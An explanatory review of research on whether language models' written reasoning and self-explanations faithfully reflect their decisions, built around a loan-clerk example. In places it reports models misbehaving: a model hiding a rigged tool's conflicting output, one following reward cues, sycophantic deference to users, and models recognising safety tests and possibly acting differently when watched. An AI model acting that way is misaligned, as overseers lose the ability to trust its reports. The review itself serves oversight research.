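*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that nobody knows the true reasoning of these models, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. The proxies often conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) compared two of them on one set of questions and found that they disagreed on 48% of the explanations, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

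Some of this conflict goes away if each measure is used to support a narrower claim. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separately measures whether a text is sufficient for the answer, complete, and necessary. Even so, one of its measures of necessity ranked two models in the opposite order from what the researchers had expected based on the models' acknowledgement of hints.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) focuses on whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. Its index compares a, how much the answer weakens when researchers interfere with the network at the positions of that text, with b, how much it weakens when they interfere at other positions. The index is (a − b) / (a + b), or zero if b is larger, apart from some safeguards for very small numbers. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.10, the index is 0.5. A high value would show that the answer depends on the text, but the text could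 still omit the reason the model argued as it did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for omitted causes without planting a hint in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For five models, they compared the concepts active when the model answered directly with those active when it wrote out its reasoning first. Many concepts were active in both cases, and removing them made the answer less likely. In a case study, some of the concepts that mattered to the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

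This supports Zaman and Srivastava's view that reasoning texts routinely leave out real causes. But it also shows that a high overlap in concepts is weak evidence that the shared concepts have a large effect. When the overlap was above the median, removing the shared concepts had an above-median effect only 54% of the time.

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts read and label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The most common signs of unfaithfulness were skipped steps (24%) and selective explanation (20%), so much of what the experts labeled unfaithful is what Zaman and Srivastava would call incomplete. The experts couldn't see inside the models either, so they could only judge whether a text looked unfaithful.

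Shen and colleagues then tested methods for detecting the texts that the experts had labelled unfaithful. On logic questions answered by a Llama model, scores ranged from 19.2 out of 100 for a method based on the text's fluency to 77.7 for a language model that reads and judges the text. The judging model's higher score may show only that it relies on the same features of the text as human readers.

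### When the written steps are part of the computation

A more optimistic argument doesn't depend on hints. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, the text is part of the computation, and it would be wrong to call it a rationalisation. Barez and colleagues accept that this may happen on difficult tasks and conclude that people should judge faithfulness task by task.

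Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the idea on Gemma-2-9B. For questions the model had answered correctly, they put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
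| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model mostly ignored errors in problems it found easy and followed them more often in problems it found hard. The school maths problems contained a different kind of error, a changed number or operation. But when Jia and Mu put numerical errors into harder arithmetic, 64.5% led to a wrong answer, so the kind of error doesn't explain the pattern.

They attribute almost all of the variation they can explain to task difficulty. However, errors expressed in words led to a wrong answer at most 24.2% of the time on the same harder arithmetic, so the kind of error seems to matter a lot there.

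In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from its internal values, and compared it with another language model that could read only the text written so far. On general knowledge questions, the probe could usually predict the answer long before the other language model could. On graduate-level science questions, their predictions tended to improve together.

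Their measure of the mismatch is near zero when the probe and the reader improve at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the general knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the text can lag behind the model even on hard questions. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on general knowledge and 30% on science, with similar accuracy.

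Boppana and colleagues also found that, on the same questions, the answer was readable earlier in larger models. A question that one model can answer only by writing out its working may be easy for a more capable one, so difficulty could provide less protection as models improve.

The most encouraging figures come from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve and clues to the answers. Some clues needed working out, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing out their reasoning, and found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

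METR calls this standard relaxed faithfulness. In one of its examples, a text says that the model saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then correctly completes the calculation from the clue. This passes because the text includes the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. Under the strict standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues consistently.

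A model therefore has to write out its working to use a difficult clue, but it doesn't have to name the source. A simple clue requires no working. When the clue was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, METR found that all the models it tested could use it without writing anything down. The branch manager's opinion is just as simple, so there is no reason to expect it to appear in the text.

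An incomplete rationale can still reveal a lot to someone who knows what to look for. METR gave a second model the question and the first model's rationale, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't.

Shen and colleagues' results are compatible with the optimistic argument, even though their experts judged 38% of the texts unfaithful on hard logic questions and only 18% on easy ones. Harder questions seem to make the written steps more necessary, but not more complete. The experts often found skipped steps or contradictions in the texts for hard questions, and a model can still depend heavily on a text that has gaps in it.

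### Which omissions matter

Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will respond to hint tests by training models to mention hints. The models might then mention every hint in the prompt, including those that had no influence. Their explanations would do well on the test but make it harder for a reader to find the cause that mattered.

Whether people call a rationale unfaithful or incomplete matters less than what the reader would do if she knew about the omitted cause. If the clerk knew that the manager's remark had changed the recommendation, she could ask again without it, or find out what the bank means by "recent". She might then approve the loan. The omission is a defect because knowing about the remark could change her decision.

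The same omission can be harmless to one reader and serious for another. Someone who only needs the sum of 36 and 59 loses nothing if the model doesn't mention its lookup table. An engineer who wants to know whether the model can add much longer numbers needs to be told about the table, because it may not work for those numbers. If the applicant's default had been from last month, the model would presumably have refused her whatever the manager thought. Leaving out his remark would then make no difference to the clerk's decision, but it could still matter to an auditor who wanted to know how easily staff can sway the model.

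## What can give grounds for relying on a rationale

The clerk can't tell from the model's text whether the manager's remark changed the recommendation. Barez and colleagues advise against treating a chain of thought as sufficient evidence of how a model decided. They want researchers to verify it and report the results, and to keep using it for communication and monitoring. Researchers have proposed several kinds of verification, which support different claims.

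### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help somebody predict the model's answers in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model answered and explained its answer. A panel of five models then predicted what it would say about another case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

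gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction right, 0 means that it didn't help, and a negative gain means that it misled the panel. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was positive for every model and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The results were similar when the panel read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 0.43 on diabetes but only 0.06 on moral dilemmas.

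The loan rule helps to show what such a score means:

approve if (steady income OR collateral) AND no recent default

The original applicant has no income, no collateral and a recent default. Six other applicants differ from her in one or two facts, and the lender refuses four of them. Someone who knows only that she was refused might predict that the lender would refuse all six.

| What the reader knows | Correct predictions | Gain |
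|---|---|---|
| The lender refused her | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| It refused her because of her default | 5 of 6 | 0.5 |
| Her default was enough, and so was having neither income nor collateral | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the reader thinks the default is the only problem. This letter scores 0.5, better than any of the 18 models, but its one wrong prediction is about an applicant who differs from her only in having no recent default, which will be her own situation if she waits. The test is still better than comparing the letter with the rule, which would have found nothing wrong. But a high average gain doesn't show that an explanation is right about the change a particular reader has in mind.

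Mayne and colleagues say that an average may not be good enough where safety is critical. They found that an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

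To test whether the useful information comes from the model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly in every family. The largest drop was from 35.9% to 31.7%, for the GPT-5 models, and the smallest was from 35.0% to 33.2%, for the Gemma 3 models. They take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decisions. That may be right, but explanations from a model without such access still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model mainly because it gives sensible reasons and the model usually behaves sensibly.

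Models can also give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, objects that a single run is taken as decisive in many tests of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues checked how much this variation mattered for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%, while the real explanations scored 35.6%. Randomness therefore accounts for some but not most of the shortfall.

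### Training models to pass the test

Developers can also use prediction as a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in five steps:

1. Take a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion, and make a copy without the cue.
2. Have the model answer both versions, and keep its chain of thought for the first.
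3. Ask a second model to read that chain of thought and predict the answer to the copy.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its chain of thought to say that the cue influenced it.
5. Train the model towards the texts that allowed a correct prediction and away from the others.

The training does not discourage the model from following cues. In one example, a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut asked whether this was wrong, and the prompt added that the user thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and argued that the matter was minor. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered that it wasn't. If a bank clerk's prompt included a remark by the branch manager and the model wrote such a sentence about the manager's view, the clerk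 would know to ask again without the remark.

On one set of logic questions, the second model identified 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts report a 35-point improvement on this kind of test, using a score that combines the two error rates. The low false-alarm rate partly addresses Zaman and Srivastava's worry that models would learn to mention every hint, whether or not it mattered.

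The improvement in prediction accuracy was much smaller, about 2 points, for ordinary variations on a question, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four sets of questions, this gain came from the model answering more consistently rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on cues didn't carry over to these variations.

Even among cues, the training worked mainly for those that recommended an answer. The combined score rose from 34 to 72 for these, but only from 53 to 57 for cues that warned against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The bank's model might therefore learn to disclose the remark "I would refuse her" but not "I wouldn't approve her", though the two mean the same to a clerk. A developer who wants to rely on this training has to test it on the kinds of influence that are likely in practice.

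Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of experiments inside the network as well. They used three kinds of question:

- What activates a given internal feature? If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- What happens if someone replaces part of the network's internal state? While a model completes "Paris is the capital of", researchers can insert values from a sentence about Rome and see whether it still writes "France".
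- What happens if someone removes part of the prompt, such as a hint?

The researchers first ran the experiments to get the right answers, then trained a copy of the model to give those answers without running the experiments. For the third kind of question, the copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and to what.

| Who explains Qwen3-8B | Fully correct about changes to its internal state | Fully correct about removing a hint |
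|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Before training, the model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it would have done so in about half. A fairly small amount of training greatly improved the model's accounts of its own behavior, so their poor quality was not inevitable.

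Li and colleagues attribute the trained copy's advantage to its privileged access to the original's workings. Another of their results suggests that being similar to the original matters more than being the same model. In describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 and the older, related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1.

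The copy is technically a second model explaining the first, a separation that worried Zachary Lipton. Its explanations are connected to the original model through the experiments that supplied the training answers, so they can only be as reliable as those experiments. To check the effect of a hint in a single prompt, anyone with access could remove the hint and run the original model again. The trained copy is useful when there are too many cases to test this way. Li and colleagues say that people must always check such descriptions with more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

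### Convincing another model

A good explanation should also lead other people to the same conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this with models by removing any statement of the answer from one model's chain of thought and giving the rest to other models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 medical calculations, five models that reasoned for themselves gave matching answers about 25% of the time. Sharing a chain of thought raised this to as much as 66%.

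Some of the matching answers were wrong. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning but only 24% with the reasoning of a much weaker model. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues further trained a small model on medical calculations. Its reasoning then made other models agree with each other 39% of the time, up from 11%, but they were no more accurate.

Pal and colleagues rightly distinguish this property from faithfulness. If the clerk gives another model the text describing a two-year-old default as "still recent", that model may well recommend refusal too. This would show that the argument leads to a refusal, but not that the first model would have recommended one without the manager's remark. The clerk might also mistake the agreement for a second opinion, even though both recommendations come from the same slanted text.

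Transfer to other models is a more suitable test for a scientist who wants to learn about the problem rather than the model. If a method for calculating a dose works only for the model that wrote it, it probably isn't a good method. But models also converge on wrong answers, so she would still have to check the method against known cases.

### Changing the state and watching the answer

All of these tests involve someone reading the text and then using it. Researchers can also change what the explanation refers to and see whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with a geography question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

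The model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers built a more readable replacement for parts of the network, with 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which. The results suggested that the model did both, with one path leading from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another leading more directly to Austin.

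The trace was only a hypothesis about the original model, because it described the replacement model. To test it, the researchers ran the prompt "the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and noted which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the original model answered "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence because the explanation had no influence on the result. If the Texas features had accompanied the answer without helping to produce it, replacing them should not have changed the answer. The researchers had labelled the features before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit them.

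An intervention supports only a fairly narrow claim. Here, it shows that the Texas features helped to produce "Austin", but not that the trace includes everything else that did. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what happens. The features come from the replacement model, which imitates the original model imperfectly. The way the researchers intervene also guarantees that some effects inside the network agree with the trace, so they consider the model's final output the best evidence.

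### Turning internal states into English

Tracing a single prompt takes a lot of work, and the result is a diagram that only a specialist can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a quicker method, which they developed at Anthropic. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes one token. The method turns an activation into a few lines of English, using two modified copies of the model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h and writes a text about it. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to produce the original numbers. If its attempt is ĥ and the average activation is m, the pair's score is

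1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The text stays readable because the researchers first train the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalise it for moving too far from that style. The texts still became more informative than the researchers expected.

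Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. For a question answered in Russian, the verbaliser's texts mentioned Russian even before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". This made the researchers suspect that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

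### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the score itself. They imagine a text that describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, somebody could delete the second part, or replace it with a false statement about the reader's social class, with little effect on the score. The score therefore barely tests the second part, which is what people want to know.

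Suppose a lender's letter gives a case number and a reason for the refusal. A clerk can use the number to find the right file whatever the reason says, so finding the right file is no evidence that the reason is correct.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from the texts harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the effect was noisy, and it covered only claims about the text the model was reading, such as which Korean dynasty it concerned. Šekrst and Geld point out that nobody tested claims about what a state does. Deleting false claims also did less harm when they were unrelated to the subject, which suggests that a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close to the right topic.

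The researchers behind the method don't treat a good score as proof either. They report that the texts make false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. They advise people to read for themes, to give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and to confirm findings in other ways. Their own case studies do this:

- **Rhyme:** the texts suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the network. About half the time, the line then ended differently as intended.
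- **Calculation:** Claude had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate trace of the network agreed.
- **Reward:** Claude was told that even numbers would be rewarded, and gave one when asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the texts and applying the edit to the network made odd answers more common. (The original behaviour was fragile and didn't reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model.)

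These checks are interventions or independent observations, so they support the findings in a way that the score can't. Šekrst and Geld accept most of them but are more cautious about the last one, which shows that some state affects the choice of number. That state could be a representation of the instructions, not a belief about rewards.

They worry more about cases where no such check is available. Developers want to know whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it has recognised the test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the texts suggested such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned it in its own writing. The measure fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it moved as expected when they pushed the network towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks artificial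 wording or a familiar exam format would change in the same way.

How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A state that tracks exam formats is already a concern if she wants to know whether the model can distinguish her tests from ordinary use. But to find out whether the model would misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching, she needs to know how the state affects its behavior, which these results don't show.

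Some evidence comes from a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor had to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an Anthropic announcement for general readers, reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it. The method therefore helps find a planted motive, but a failure to find one would be very weak evidence that a model has none.

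Šekrst and Geld also criticise the announcement for describing the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which could lead a regulator to treat the output as testimony. Anthropic warns in the same announcement that the texts can be wrong. More practically, Šekrst and Geld propose printing the two kinds of claim separately and labelling any claim about what a state does as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They suggest using the rhyme experiment as a routine check, in which an engineer edits one claim, sees whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, applies the change to the model and watches its behaviour.

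The computation required limits how often anyone can do this. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so even one long transcript is too much to process in full.

### Building models that people can read

Rudin proposed using a readable model from the start instead of explaining a black box. Something like this may be possible for small language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. The researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each of a set of simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text similarly well.

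The researchers also removed only that small part, leaving the rest of the network alone, and performance on the task collapsed. The part was therefore both necessary and sufficient, unlike either of the loan applicant's reasons. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

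Sparse models lose some capability because they lack most of the connections in an ordinary network. The follow-up describes them as keeping "some language modeling capability", and they must be larger to match an ordinary model. This fits the judgement of Barez and colleagues that readable language models would be impractically large. The original researchers also tried connecting a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, with simple conversions between their internal states. That might make a capable model easier to study, but people would again be reading one model to understand another, and would need to test whether the two work alike.

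### Checking the answer instead

Sometimes a user doesn't need the rationale because they can check the answer themselves. In the experiment with the rigged tool, Claude's answer of 491 was correct, and a user could confirm this by doing the sum, whether Claude had calculated the number, remembered it or copied it. But a user who wanted to know whether the tool worked would have been misled, because Claude didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

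Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If it accepts a model's proof, the theorem is true, and a reader doesn't have to trust any account of how the model found the proof. A checker would have rejected Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solution to the Putnam problem, which reached the right answer but left out most of the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means.

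When the written reasoning is the product, it can be judged as an argument rather than as a report on the model. Part of many ordinary rationales can be judged the same way. A clerk can compare a recommendation with the loan rule, and a doctor can look up a guideline that a model cites. Such checking is often the best use of a rationale, because it turns one hard question into several that a person can check. Where a person can't check them, seeing arguments both for and against an answer may help a little, though the evidence for that is weak.

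Most decisions discussed in work on explainable AI have no equivalent of a proof checker. A hospital that admits a patient with pneumonia never learns whether she would have survived at home. A lender finds out whether the people it approves repay their loans, but not whether the people it refuses would have. It can test its model on past borrowers, but they are all people someone chose to lend to.

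A correct answer also doesn't settle questions about the reasons for it. Anyone who has the loan rule and the three facts about our applicant can confirm that the lender was right to refuse her, but she still needs to know that waiting won't be enough.
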